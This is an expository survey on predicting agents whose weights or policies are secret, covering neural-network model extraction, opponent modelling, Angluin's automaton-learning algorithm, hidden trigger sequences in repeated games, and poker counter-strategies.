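# Predicting an agent from its behaviour when its weights and policy are secret

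## What is withheld, what can be observed, and how prediction is measured

An agent is a system that takes in information about its situation and acts on it, such as a poker program, a pricing algorithm, or a language model that haggles for a customer. Its owner usually keeps something about it secret. A trading firm guards the code of its strategies, and an AI company guards its models' weights (the numbers that determine what a neural network computes). A business with a customer chatbot often hides the instructions it gave the chatbot. Owners keep these things secret partly because they are expensive to build, and partly because a rival who could predict the agent's moves could prepare for them or steer the agent into a mistake.

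Anyone who deals with an agent can observe and record its behaviour, even when its weights and policy are secret. The claim to be tested is that this secrecy therefore does not keep the agent unpredictable to adversaries. Outsiders have tried to predict agents as different as small automata in repeated games and language models whose answers became training data for other language models.

The claim is too vague to be true or false until we specify what the owner keeps secret, how the outsider can observe the agent, how good a prediction has to be, and how much time the outsider has. The *target* is the agent whose behaviour someone tries to predict, and the *modeller* is the outsider who builds the predictive model.

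### Internals, policy and access

The target's *internals* are whatever produces its behaviour and can stay secret, such as weights, code, prompts and control logic. Its *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that maps what it has seen to what it does. Many different internals can produce the same policy, though people often confuse the two.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) shows that queries cannot recover the exact weights of a network built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying everything that feeds into one unit by a positive number and dividing the weights leading out of it by the same number leaves the network's outputs unchanged. So does reordering the units or adding one that never fires. A modeller can therefore at best find the class of networks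 that all behave like the target. This is some comfort to an owner who cares about the exact weights, but it doesn't protect against someone who only wants to know what the agent will do next.

Access to an agent's real parameters can still improve results. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained agents to allow for the effect of their own play on the other player's next learning step. The basic form of the method reads the other player's parameters directly. One test was the Coin Game, where a red and a blue player each earn a point for any coin they pick up, but red loses two points whenever blue takes a red coin, and vice versa. Pairs of agents with access to each other's parameters learned to pick up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When each agent had to estimate the other's policy from its play, the figure fell to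 around 60%. Ordinary learners collected coins indiscriminately, so agents using estimates still cooperated to some extent, but noise in the estimates lost much of the cooperation.

What the modeller can learn depends on how it gets its evidence as well as on what the owner hides. In *passive observation*, the modeller watches the target act in situations it did not choose, as when a trader reads a public record of orders. With *query access*, the modeller chooses the inputs or moves and sees the response. Queries to a classifier can return different amounts of detail, which Jagielski and colleagues list in increasing order, from only the most likely label, through confidence scores for some or all labels, to the raw numbers used to compute those scores. In a game, the modeller's own moves serve as queries, but they can also change how the other player behaves afterwards, which is mostly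 not a problem with a web service.

A modeller may also start with part of the internals. Many image classifiers and language systems are public pretrained models that someone has trained a little further, so anyone who downloads the same base model already has most of what the owner has. The modeller then has to infer only the further training, or perhaps only a prompt. This advantage is separate from query access, and it can let the modeller learn much more from a few observations.

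*Model extraction* means using queries to copy a model or recover some of its parameters. It often uses *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. A *surrogate* is a copy that the modeller uses in place of the target when planning or testing.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Suppose a classifier gives the right answer on 90 images out of 100. A copy that gets all 100 right is better at the task and worse as a prediction of the target, because it disagrees with the target on ten images. *Fidelity* is how often the copy gives the same output as the target, mistakes included. Accuracy is how often an output is correct. Written out:

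fidelity = Pr[copy(x) = target(x)]
accuracy = Pr[copy(x) = correct answer for x]

with x drawn from some stated collection of inputs. A thief who wants a free classifier needs accuracy. An adversary looking for errors to provoke needs fidelity, and needs it most where the target is wrong.

A fidelity figure means little unless the inputs it was measured on are stated. Jagielski and colleagues gave a modeller nearly every advantage, including the target's exact training set, and had it train copies of a classifier of clothing images. When the copies' random starting weights and order of training examples differed from the target's, they matched it on 93.4% of ordinary test images. Agreement dropped to 67.1% on images altered to fool the target, and to 60.2% on random noise. When all the controllable randomness was matched to the target's, agreement on ordinary images rose only to 93.7%. The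 paper treats about 93.4% as a ceiling for this kind of copying, but it can only be a ceiling for one task, because a copy of a house-number classifier in the same paper reached 97.6% after 4,000 queries. The drop in agreement outside ordinary inputs seems to be the more general finding.

That fall is one example of the difficulty of predicting *off-path behaviour*, which is what the target would do in situations that its observed play never reached. This problem has no complete solution. Jagielski and colleagues prove that a small network can hide such behaviour from any feasible number of queries. If each input value is one of 256 possibilities, as with a pixel's brightness, a network with a single hidden layer of 30 units can output zero on all but a fraction 256⁻¹⁰ of its inputs. In the worst case, a modeller needs on the order of 10²⁴ queries to find the exception. Most agents are surely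 not built like this, but a record of ordinary behaviour cannot rule it out.

### Ways to model an opponent

*Opponent modelling* means estimating another player's policy, type or goals from its play. The name comes from research on competitive games such as chess, but researchers also use it for modelling partners. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of an agent as a function that takes part of the observed history and returns a prediction, such as the agent's next action, its goal, or a broader class like "aggressive". The paper sorts the literature into seven families of methods, three of which matter most for predicting actions.

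*Policy reconstruction* starts from an arbitrary or idealised model and fits it to the observed actions. The standard fit is maximum likelihood: choose the parameters under which the actions that the target took would have been most probable. Foerster and colleagues write it as

θ̂ = argmax_θ Σₜ log π_θ(uₜ | sₜ)

where sₜ is the situation at time t, uₜ is what the target did in it, and π_θ(uₜ | sₜ) is the probability that a policy with parameters θ gives to that action. If the policy ignores the situation altogether, the answer is very simple. For a player who made move i on nᵢ occasions out of n, the sum is Σᵢ nᵢ log pᵢ, and the probabilities that maximise it while adding up to one are pᵢ = nᵢ/n. The best estimate is just the observed frequency. Game theorists have used this rule since 1951 under the name of fictitious play.

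It is hard to know what the target's choice depends on. A player who keeps repeating rock, paper, scissors in that order plays each move a third of the time, so a modeller who counts only overall frequencies will mistake the player for a random one. Counting separately by the target's previous move reveals the pattern. But each added condition leaves less data for each case. If a policy may depend on the last n observations, each with m possible values, there are up to mⁿ distributions to learn. Albrecht and Stone therefore list the need for many observations among this family's weaknesses.

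*Type-based reasoning* needs fewer observations because it assumes more. The modeller lists complete candidate policies, gives each a prior probability, and after every action raises the probability of the candidates that predicted it well. A few observations can be enough if the list includes the true policy or something close to it. Otherwise, the modeller can become confident in a wrong candidate, and updating the probabilities won't reveal that the whole list is wrong.

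*Recursive reasoning* simulates the target's own thinking, including what the target believes about the modeller. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who expects rock plays paper, and a player who expects that reply plays scissors. The regress has to stop somewhere, usually at a fixed depth where the modeller assumes some simple behaviour, and the prediction depends on that depth. If a naive player would play rock and the modeller expects the target to be one step above naive, the modeller plays scissors. It loses if the target is in fact naive, and draws if the target reasons one step further than expected and also plays scissors. The method also assumes that the target is rational, which is a problem when the aim is to catch its mistakes.

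### Rock, paper, scissors by the numbers

A target might play rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, choosing independently each round. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss -1. A modeller who always plays paper beats rock 40% of the time and loses to scissors 30% of the time, so the target loses an average of 0.1 points a round.

How long does it take to find this out by watching? The *interaction count* is the number of rounds, games or queries that a modeller needs for a stated accuracy. For a single frequency, Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe answer: after n independent rounds, the chance that the observed frequency is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Set that chance to δ and solve for n:

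n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A sensible margin here is ε = 1/30, half the distance between 40% and the one third of a uniformly random player. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so ln(2/δ) is about 3.69 and n is about 1,660 rounds. Halving the margin quadruples the number of rounds. The inequality is cautious because it has to hold for any true frequency. A normal approximation for a 40% event gives about 830 rounds.

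Many more rounds are needed if the target's choice may depend on earlier rounds. Each round of rock-paper-scissors has nine possible outcomes. If the choice may depend on the previous outcome, and all nine are equally common, 1,660 observations of each take about 15,000 rounds. If it may depend on the last two outcomes, the total exceeds 134,000.

A good list of possible types reduces the number of rounds the modeller needs to observe. Suppose the modeller knows that the target either plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, or plays uniformly at random, and thinks the two equally likely. Each rock multiplies the odds in favour of the 40/30/30 player by 1.2, and each other move multiplies them by 0.9. If the target is the 40/30/30 player, the odds take roughly 300 rounds to reach 19 to 1. But if the target is a player missing from the list, who plays paper 40% of the time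 and rock and scissors 30% each, then after about 155 rounds the modeller will typically be 95% sure that it faces the uniformly random player, even though always playing scissors would win an average of 0.1 a round.

All these counts assume that the policy doesn't change. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a fixed opponent needs no special handling, because a learner can treat it as part of the environment. A changing opponent is harder to handle. In their simplified soccer game, the opponent switched at random between an attacking and a defending mode from one game to the next. A learner trained only against the defending mode scored 0.504 a game against it and −0.272 against the attacking mode, while a learner trained only against the attacking mode scored 0.897 against that mode. Learners with a component for recognising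 the opponent's current behaviour scored about 0.87 against the attacker and 0.49 against the defender. Two hand-written modes make an easy test, but the results show that a learner trained against one policy can lose when the opponent switches to another.

### Prediction, exploitation and the key

Knowing an agent's policy, predicting its next move and gaining an advantage from either are different things. A policy's *exploitability* is how much more than the value of the game an opponent can gain by knowing the policy and playing the best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, the value of the game is zero.

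| Target's policy | Best reply | Exploitability per round | Best guess at next move is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | Paper | 1 | 100% |
| Rock, paper, scissors in rotation | The move that beats the next in line | 1 | 100% |
| Rock 40%, paper 30%, scissors 30% | Paper | 0.1 | 40% |
| One third each at random | Any | 0 | 33% |

A modeller who knows the uniformly random player's exact probabilities still gains no advantage over it. Fidelity is also a poor measure for random players, because two perfect copies of the 40/30/30 player, drawing independently, make the same move only 34% of the time. For such targets it makes more sense to compare probabilities than individual moves.

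A player can also profit before it has an accurate model of its opponent. Against the 40/30/30 player, average winnings from always playing paper are two standard errors above zero after about 275 rounds, long before the frequencies can be estimated to within 1/30. With this in mind, He et al. designed their learner to maximise reward rather than simulate the opponent accurately. When they added the task of predicting the opponent's next action, average reward rose slightly in one version (from 0.660 to 0.672) and fell slightly in another (from 0.675 to 0.664).

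Agents do not necessarily learn the safe policy. Matching pennies is a two-move game similar to rock-paper-scissors, and its only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of ordinary learners playing it ended up with nearly deterministic strategies, which are easy to exploit. The owner of such an agent depends on nobody working out its policy.

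Cryptographers have faced this situation since at least 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must not depend on the secrecy of its method, because the enemy will eventually capture the method. Kerckhoffs's principle, as now stated, is that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. A key is short and users can change it at will, but replacing a whole method is slow and expensive, so an owner who relies on a secret method is in serious trouble once it leaks.

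The uniformly random player meets Kerckhoffs's standard. Its owner can publish the policy because the key is the next round's random draw, which does not exist before the round and is useless afterwards. The 40/30/30 player relies on keeping its method secret, but every move reveals a little of it. Much the same applies to weights and prompts, at least insofar as they determine a policy that others can benefit from knowing.

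Some agents don't need a random draw as their key, and others can't use one. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly will never lose, even if its opponent knows every reply in advance. A bank's loan-screening agent would be unpredictable if it approved applications at random, but it would be useless to the bank. It has to treat similar applications alike, so an applicant who finds one of its regular mistakes can expect the same mistake next time.

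## Hidden finite-state strategies in repeated games

A target is easiest to model when it has a small memory and no randomness. Its whole policy fits in a small diagram, and mathematicians have worked out how many interactions it takes to recover one. Many of the examples come from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) in each round. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

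### Strategies as automata

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. When the machine is a strategy, each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines the next state.

| Strategy | State | Move it plays | Next state if the modeller cooperates | Next state if the modeller defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 (start) | C | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | D | 1 | 2 |
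| Grim trigger | 1 (start) | C | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | D | 2 | 2 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1 (start) | C | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | C | 1 | 3 |
| | 3 | D | 1 | 3 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the modeller's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the modeller's first defection and then defects forever. Their transition tables differ in only one entry, which gives the next state when the modeller cooperates after defecting. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after the modeller defects twice in a row. Its states 1 and 2 play the same move, so the modeller can't tell from that move alone which of the two the target is in.

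If the modeller always cooperates, all three strategies cooperate forever, and the modeller cannot tell them apart. Even a varied record is hard to turn into a model. Some automaton with one state per recorded round will always fit, but it only replays the record, so the modeller wants the smallest automaton that fits. Gold and Angluin proved that finding it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

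### Angluin's algorithm

Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, got around this difficulty by letting the modeller choose the moves and find out where its model fails. Her algorithm, L*, uses two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, the modeller starts a fresh game, plays a chosen sequence of moves, and notes what the target plays next. In an *equivalence query*, the modeller proposes a complete automaton and either learns that it is correct or receives a *counterexample*, a sequence on which it is wrong. No opponent would answer an equivalence query, but the modeller can use its model until a prediction fails, and the failure is a counterexample.

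Suppose the target is tit-for-two-tats. The steps below follow the version of L* in the Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*.

1. The modeller checks the target's opening move, its move after C, and its move after D. All three are C, so the first model has one state and always cooperates.
2. The modeller plays on with this model and at some point opens a game with two defections. The model predicts C, but the target plays D.
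3. The model had assumed that one defection leaves the target in its starting state. That can't be right, because a further defection brings retaliation in one case and none in the other. The modeller adds a second state, and a new test to separate it from the first: what does the target do after one more defection?
4. Under the new test, the sequence DD matches neither known state, so it becomes a third. Every longer sequence the modeller now tries matches one of the three.

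The finished observation table looks like this:

| Modeller's moves so far | Target's next move | Target's move after one more defection | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | C | C | 1 |
| D | C | D | 2 |
| DD | D | D | 3 |
| C | C | C | 1 |
| DC | C | C | 1 |
| DDC | C | C | 1 |
| DDD | D | D | 3 |

The first three rows define the states and the other four give the remaining arrows, which produces the diagram of tit-for-two-tats. For example, the row for DC matches the row for the start, so cooperating in state 2 returns the target to state 1.

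The table took 11 different experiments, none longer than four moves. The lecture notes prove a general limit. For a target with S states, a modeller with A possible moves, and counterexamples of at most ℓ moves, L* needs at most S equivalence queries and

S²(1 + A) + S log₂ ℓ

membership queries. That comes to 30 for tit-for-two-tats, and to a little over 30,000 for a target with 100 states and two moves. The logarithm comes from a binary search for the point in a counterexample where the model went wrong. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so a target with S states can surprise the modeller at most S − 1 times.

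The same counterexample can refute more than one model. The notes also run the algorithm on a four-state rule that, in game terms, defects exactly when the number of the modeller's defections so far leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The first model never defects, and three defections in a row by the modeller refute it. The same three defections refute the second model, which has two states, and the third model is correct.

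*Model learning*, a review of such methods, reports that the most efficient algorithms in use still follow Angluin's approach. Their weak point in practice is the equivalence query, because a wrong model can match the agent's behaviour for a long time. A modeller who tests a model on 300 random sequences and finds no error can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of sequences drawn the same way. However, an owner who wants to hide a behaviour will have it triggered only by sequences that random testing is unlikely to produce.

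### From L* to an opponent model

*Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) uses automaton learning to play against an unknown opponent. Its method has a planning part and a learning part.

Planning is fairly easy once the modeller has an automaton, because the payoff and next state are known for every move in every state. The modeller looks for the sequence of moves with the highest long-run payoff. Against tit-for-two-tats, the best sequence alternates between defecting and cooperating. The target never sees two defections in a row, so it never retaliates, and the modeller earns 5 and 3 in turn. That averages 4 a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. The same alternation earns only 2.5 a round against tit-for-tat, so a modeller that mistakes tit-for-tat for tit-for-two-tats does worse than if it had always cooperated.

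The learning algorithm has no teacher and cannot start a new game for each experiment. It keeps a table like the one in L*, fills in the entries that play has revealed so far, and makes provisional guesses for the rest. When the target makes a move the model did not predict, the algorithm revises its guesses or adds states to the model.

A modeller that always plays the best reply to its current model may never discover that the model is wrong. If it believes its opponent plays tit-for-tat, it will cooperate every round. An opponent that actually plays tit-for-two-tats will then cooperate too, so the modeller will never see evidence of its mistake. Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, therefore added deliberate exploration. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, their learner did better than agents that didn't adapt and better than reinforcement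 learners, which improve by trial and error, and exploration improved its results significantly. The method assumes that the target is a finite automaton, so these results are weak evidence of how it would do against other kinds of opponent.

### When the match cannot restart

Every membership query in L* starts from the target's opening state, but a modeller in one long match may be unable to return the target to that state. Some targets are easy to reset. For example, a single C returns tit-for-tat or tit-for-two-tats to its start. But no fixed sequence resets the rule that counts defections in fours, because each defection advances the count by one from any state and cooperation leaves it unchanged, so different starting counts stay different.

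Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire solved this in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (1993). A homing sequence is a series of moves after which the target's replies reveal which state it has ended up in. That state can vary with the one it started in. For the counting rule, D, D, C is a homing sequence. Afterwards, the count is 0 if the target replied C, D, C; 1 if it replied D, C, C; 2 if it replied C, C, C; and 3 if it replied C, C, D.

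The modeller plays the homing sequence before each experiment and runs a separate copy of L* for each pattern of replies. All the experiments in one copy then start from the same state, as they would after a restart. The modeller doesn't need to know a homing sequence in advance. If the same experiment gives two different results after the same pattern of replies, the sequence has failed to separate two states, and the modeller lengthens it by adding that experiment. The procedure still relies on counterexamples.

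*Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries*, published in 1995 by Yoav Freund, Michael Kearns and colleagues, extended this line of work to automata whose moves are partly random. Its algorithm learns to play any game against such a target if the target has a low *cover time*, the number of rounds that random play needs to visit every state. Because the moves are partly random, the modeller must estimate their frequencies separately in each state, and each estimate takes hundreds or thousands of observations under Hoeffding's inequality. The restriction to low cover times is a greater limitation than the number of observations, because it excludes the targets that are hardest to learn about.

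### Secret sequences

Suppose a target always cooperates unless the modeller opens the game with one particular sequence of k moves, after which the target defects forever. The automaton needs only k + 2 states: k to count the correct moves so far, one for after a mistake, and one for after the full sequence.

Every wrong opening gets the same replies, so each game rules out only one of the 2ᵏ possible openings. In the worst case, the modeller has to try all of them before it sees the target defect. With k = 20, the automaton has 22 states and the modeller may need 1,048,576 games.

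Angluin's polynomial bound still holds, but only because an equivalence query would return the secret as a counterexample. With equivalence queries, about 1,550 experiments are enough to learn the 22-state target. Without them, the model "always cooperates" passes the 300 random tests almost every time, because it is wrong on fewer than one random opening in a million. It therefore has nearly perfect fidelity but misses the only behaviour the owner was hiding. The modeller does no better when the target can't be restarted. Even if a wrong move only sends the target back to the start of the count, random play takes about 2.1 million rounds on average to complete the sequence. Cryptographic methods can hide behaviour even more thoroughly.

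This case refutes the much lower figure in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which gives O(S·|A|) as the number of membership queries needed to identify an opponent with S states and |A| available moves. For the 22-state target, S·|A| is 44. The O notation allows for a constant factor, but that factor would have to be about 24,000 here and about 17 million for a secret of 30 moves, so no constant works for every secret length.

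The figure may come from the number of arrows in the target's diagram, which is S·|A|. Checking each arrow once would be enough if the modeller could see the target's state and move it to any other state. But the states are hidden, and reaching one of them may take a sequence of actions that the modeller cannot guess.

The benchmark's experiments don't depend on this bound, because its opponents follow much simpler rules. A language model plays one or two exploratory games against a hidden strategy, and the benchmark compares its later score with the best possible score. After one exploratory game, the best models scored 79% of that maximum against easy opponents and 35% against hard ones, while university students scored 88% and 65%. After two, the models scored 83% and 52%, and the students 98% and 100%, though the students faced only four of the hard opponents. Newer models have replaced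 these mid-2025 ones, so the gap between models and students may well have changed.

### Probes that cannot be undone

Even successful experiments can lower the modeller's payoff, and grim trigger is the extreme case. Suppose 100 rounds remain, the target has cooperated so far, and the modeller wants to know whether it would tolerate exploitation. The modeller defects once, cooperates once while observing the target's reply, and then plays the best response to the strategy it has inferred.

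| Target | Total payoff with the probe | Total payoff from steady cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 498 | 300 |
| Tit-for-tat | 299 | 300 |
| Grim trigger | 103 | 300 |

If the target either always cooperates or plays tit-for-tat, the probe is worth making when the chance that it always cooperates is above about 0.5%. The threshold rises to about 50% if the alternative is grim trigger. Once grim trigger starts defecting, the modeller can no longer learn how it would have responded to anything else. Homing sequences don't help, because grim trigger never returns to its cooperative state.

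Carmel and Markovitch (1998) built this kind of calculation into a learner that uses type-based reasoning over several models of the opponent. It scores each move by both its long-run payoff and how much it would reveal about the opponent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this did better than the other exploration methods they tried.

Many theoretical guarantees leave out opponents like grim trigger. *Universal Reinforcement Learning* (Farias, Moallemi and colleagues, 2007) presents a learner for environments, including opponents, that depend on an unknown number of past rounds. The learner stores stretches of past play in a tree, an idea borrowed from data compression, and uses longer stretches for its predictions as they recur. It occasionally moves at random to keep learning. In the long run its average payoff reaches the best possible, provided that this best average is the same from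 every starting point. Grim trigger violates this assumption because the best average is 3 before the learner's first defection and 1 afterwards. The paper acknowledges that early actions can be critical in such cases, and that its analysis then covers only the part of the game in which the learner ends up. Because the learner makes random moves, it will sooner or later defect against grim trigger, and the guarantee then covers only an average of 1 a round.

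### Unknown memory length

*Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization in Repeated Games* (Masoumian and Wright, 2024) gives bounds on *regret* when nothing is irreversible. Regret is the payoff that the modeller loses over T rounds compared with the long-run average of the best response. The opponent's move, which may be random, depends on the last m rounds, and the modeller knows an upper limit M on m but not m itself. The bounds show how long the modeller plays badly, but not how many rounds it needs to identify the policy.

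Their algorithm runs a separate learner for each candidate memory length. It favours the learner whose guaranteed regret is smallest so far, and drops a candidate when its earnings are too low to be consistent with its own guarantee and with what the longer-memory learners have earned. If the modeller has A moves and the opponent B, the regret is at most of the order of

M · (sp · A^(m+1) · B^m)^(3/2) · √T

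apart from logarithmic factors, where sp measures how much the starting position can matter. The modeller could also skip the search and assume the longest memory, M, from the start. Going by the guarantees, the search is an improvement only if the true memory is less than roughly a third of M.

No algorithm can avoid exponential growth. Masoumian and Wright prove that for some games and opponents, even a modeller who knows m must suffer regret of at least the order of

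(1/m) · √((A·B)^(m−1) · T)

Dividing by T gives the average loss per round. To reduce this to ε, the modeller needs on the order of (A·B)^(m−1)/(m²ε²) rounds. With three moves on each side and ε = 0.1, the expression gives about 26,000 for a memory of five rounds and 387 million for a memory of ten. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, so these figures indicate only how fast the requirement grows. The upper bound grows much faster, by a factor of 729 for each additional round remembered, compared with about nine for the lower bound, so it is still unclear how much harder the problem becomes when the memory length is unknown.

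Memory length is an imperfect guide to how hard a strategy is to learn. Grim trigger cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round, and otherwise defects. It needs to remember only that round, including its own move, so by this measure it is among the simplest opponents. But Masoumian and Wright assume that the modeller can always return to any situation it could have stayed in. Grim trigger violates this assumption because, after the first defection, the modeller can never get back to mutual cooperation.

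### How large the modeller has to be

A modeller's memory can also be limited. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, treats the modeller as an automaton too, and asks how many states it needs to beat every target with n states. Odds and evens is another name for matching pennies, and to "beat" a target is to win all but a finite number of rounds. Makarov proves that about 2ⁿ states are enough, up to a polynomial factor, and that no automaton with substantially fewer than 2ⁿ states can beat every target.

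In an earlier guess-and-check construction by Elchanan Ben-Porath, the modeller assumes that the target is the first automaton on a list of all n-state automata, plays the best reply, and moves to the next candidate after any loss. For n = 10, the list has about 10²⁴ entries. Makarov's construction needs far fewer candidates because a modeller who keeps winning never needs to know what the target does after winning a round. The modeller needs only the sequence of moves that the target makes while losing, which must eventually repeat. For n = 10, there are fewer than 41,000 such sequences. The half of the target's diagram that covers its behaviour after a win stays off-path, and the modeller can win forever without knowing it.

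Because the modeller throws away information, it no longer knows which state the target will be in when a guess fails, so it has to try each sequence many times in a random order. For n = 10, Makarov's formulas give an automaton of up to about 900 million states, far more than 2¹⁰. Keeping track of the current state takes only 30 bits of memory, though, since b bits can represent 2ᵇ states.

The number of states the modeller needs depends heavily on what the owner keeps secret. If the modeller knows everything about the automaton except its starting state, n² states are enough, and Makarov's numerical checks for n up to 4 suggest that n may be enough. If the owner also hides the moves attached to the states, the number can rise to nearly 2ⁿ, even when the modeller knows the order in which a losing target goes through its states.

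Ben-Porath also proved that if the modeller's number of states grows more slowly than exponentially in n, the target's number of states, the modeller's advantage vanishes as n grows and the value of the repeated game approaches that of a single round. This result protects the owner only against modellers whose memory in bits is small compared with n. For a 1,000-state automaton, that means much less than 1,000 bits, and any phone has billions. The time a modeller needs is a more realistic protection, since in Makarov's construction for ten-state targets, the modeller may lose tens of millions of rounds before it starts to win for good.

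## Poker opponents modelled from the hands they play

A poker player, unlike a finite-state opponent in a repeated game, responds to private cards as well as to moves that the modeller can see. The modeller therefore often sees a decision but not the cards behind it. Most research on this problem uses heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game. Each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear in stages, with a round of betting at each stage. A player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the other player's bet) or raise by a fixed amount. If nobody folds, both players show their cards and the better hand wins.

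### What the cards hide

Suppose a target gets strong and weak hands equally often and bets half the time. It might bet only its strong hands, or ignore its cards and bet at random. A modeller with a middling hand should fold to a bet under the first policy and call under the second. But if the modeller always folds, it never sees the target's cards and can't tell the two policies apart, however many bets it observes. To see the cards, it often has to pay to call. Each time it calls and sees a strong hand, the odds in favour of the first policy double, so five such calls take even odds to 32 to 1. A single weak hand rules the first policy out.

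Luck makes it hard to tell from winnings whether an opponent model works. Poker researchers measure winnings in millibets (mb), thousandths of the fixed bet used in the first two rounds. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mb a hand, and Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, say a strong player can hope to win about 50 mb. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 6,000 mb, so it can take more than a million hands to confirm an advantage of 10 mb a hand.

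The game also has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so a modeller will almost never see the same situation twice and has to generalise from similar ones.

### Learning from two hundred hands

A human opponent may play only two or three hundred hands in total. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper first presented in 2005, tried to learn from so few with type-based reasoning, starting from a prior distribution over policies. When the target shows its cards d, the probability of the hand under a policy β is proportional to

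Πᵢ β(bᵢ | zᵢ, d)

where bᵢ is the target's i-th action and zᵢ is the public information at that point. When someone folds, the modeller doesn't know d, so it adds up the same product over every pair of cards d′ that the target could have held:

Σ_d′ Πᵢ β(bᵢ | zᵢ, d′)

A folded hand is therefore still evidence, but weaker evidence, because many policies can explain it with different cards.

Southey and colleagues first tested the method on Leduc hold'em, a small game with six cards and two betting rounds. The modeller drew 1,000 candidate policies from its prior and played 200 hands against an opponent drawn from the same prior. It won more than an equilibrium player would have, and two of its three versions reached a steady winning rate within ten hands. The researchers acknowledge that no test could be more favourable to a Bayesian method than this one. Against an equilibrium player, which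 the prior described poorly, one candidate still became much more probable than the other 999 in under 20 hands, even though it was almost certainly wrong.

A rival program that relied on observed frequencies could wrongly estimate that its opponent always had a winning hand, and start folding. It then saw no more of the opponent's cards, so it couldn't correct the estimate. Carmel and Markovitch's learners needed deliberate exploration for much the same reason.

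In full Texas hold'em, the Bayesian modeller used an expert's description of poker players with ten adjustable parameters, such as how often a player bluffs. After 200 hands, the Bayesian modeller was only slightly ahead of the frequency-based program, even though the opponents again came from the Bayesian modeller's own prior.

### What a best response risks

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, gave the modeller far more data, typically 5 million hands with the target's cards visible in every one. Their *frequentist best response* works in four steps:

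1. Group similar cards together, which reduces the game to about 6 × 10⁹ states.
2. Count how often the target takes each action in each grouped situation, and treat these frequencies as its policy.
3. Assume that the target calls wherever there are no observations.
4. Compute the most profitable reply to this model.

The opponent-modelling method was tested on seven poker programs. The table gives winnings in millibets per hand and includes a near-equilibrium program for comparison. The "others" are the remaining six programs and the near-equilibrium one.

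| Target | Near-equilibrium program against target | Best response against target | Best response against others (average) | Restricted response against target | Restricted response against others (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 |
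| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | −2 | 31 | 57 |

The best responses did very well against the programs they were designed to beat. A60 lost nearly three times as much to its best response as it would have lost by folding every hand. But that best response lost heavily to every other program, and all the other best responses lost to A60, even though A60 is weak. A small error in the model can substantially reduce winnings. S1239 and S1399 were produced by the same algorithm and differ only in how long it ran, but the best response to S1399 won about 30% less from S1239 than the best response to S1239 did.

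The last two columns show a more cautious method, the *restricted Nash response*. The modeller assumes that the target follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the modeller most, then computes an equilibrium of this modified game. The result is the ordinary best response if p is 1 and an ordinary equilibrium policy if p is 0. The method can be used against a new version of a program when the modeller knows the old version and expects the two to play, say, 75% of hands identically.

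The 40/30/30 player of rock-paper-scissors, who favours rock, shows why this is a good compromise. With p = 0.9, the restricted response is to play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. On average, it wins 0.067 a round if the model is right and loses at most 0.33 if it is wrong. Always playing paper wins 0.1 if the model is right but can lose 1. A simpler strategy, playing paper a third of the time and choosing at random otherwise, also limits the loss to 0.33 but wins only 0.033, half as much as the restricted response.

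Johanson and colleagues prove that this holds in general: no policy with the same or lower exploitability can win more against the model. Suppose the restricted response has exploitability ε, and v is the value of the game. Against the imagined target it earns

p · (winnings against the model) + (1 − p) · (v − ε)

Another policy with exploitability of at most ε gets at least v − ε from the second part. If it also won more against the model than the restricted response does, it would earn more in total. That is impossible, because the restricted response is the best reply to this target.

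In the poker experiments, the researchers chose p so that each response had an exploitability of about 100 mb within the simplified game. This choice gave up most of the winnings against A60 and A80 but almost none against the three S programs.

Because a modeller may not know which opponent it faces, Johanson and colleagues gave an adaptive player four ready-made responses and let it choose among them by their results over 1,000 hands. With restricted responses, the player beat two unfamiliar competition programs by more than the near-equilibrium player did, but it did poorly against them with ordinary best responses. Luck moves the average of an ordinary 1,000-hand match by about 190 mb, so a player choosing by results is likely to detect only large differences between responses.

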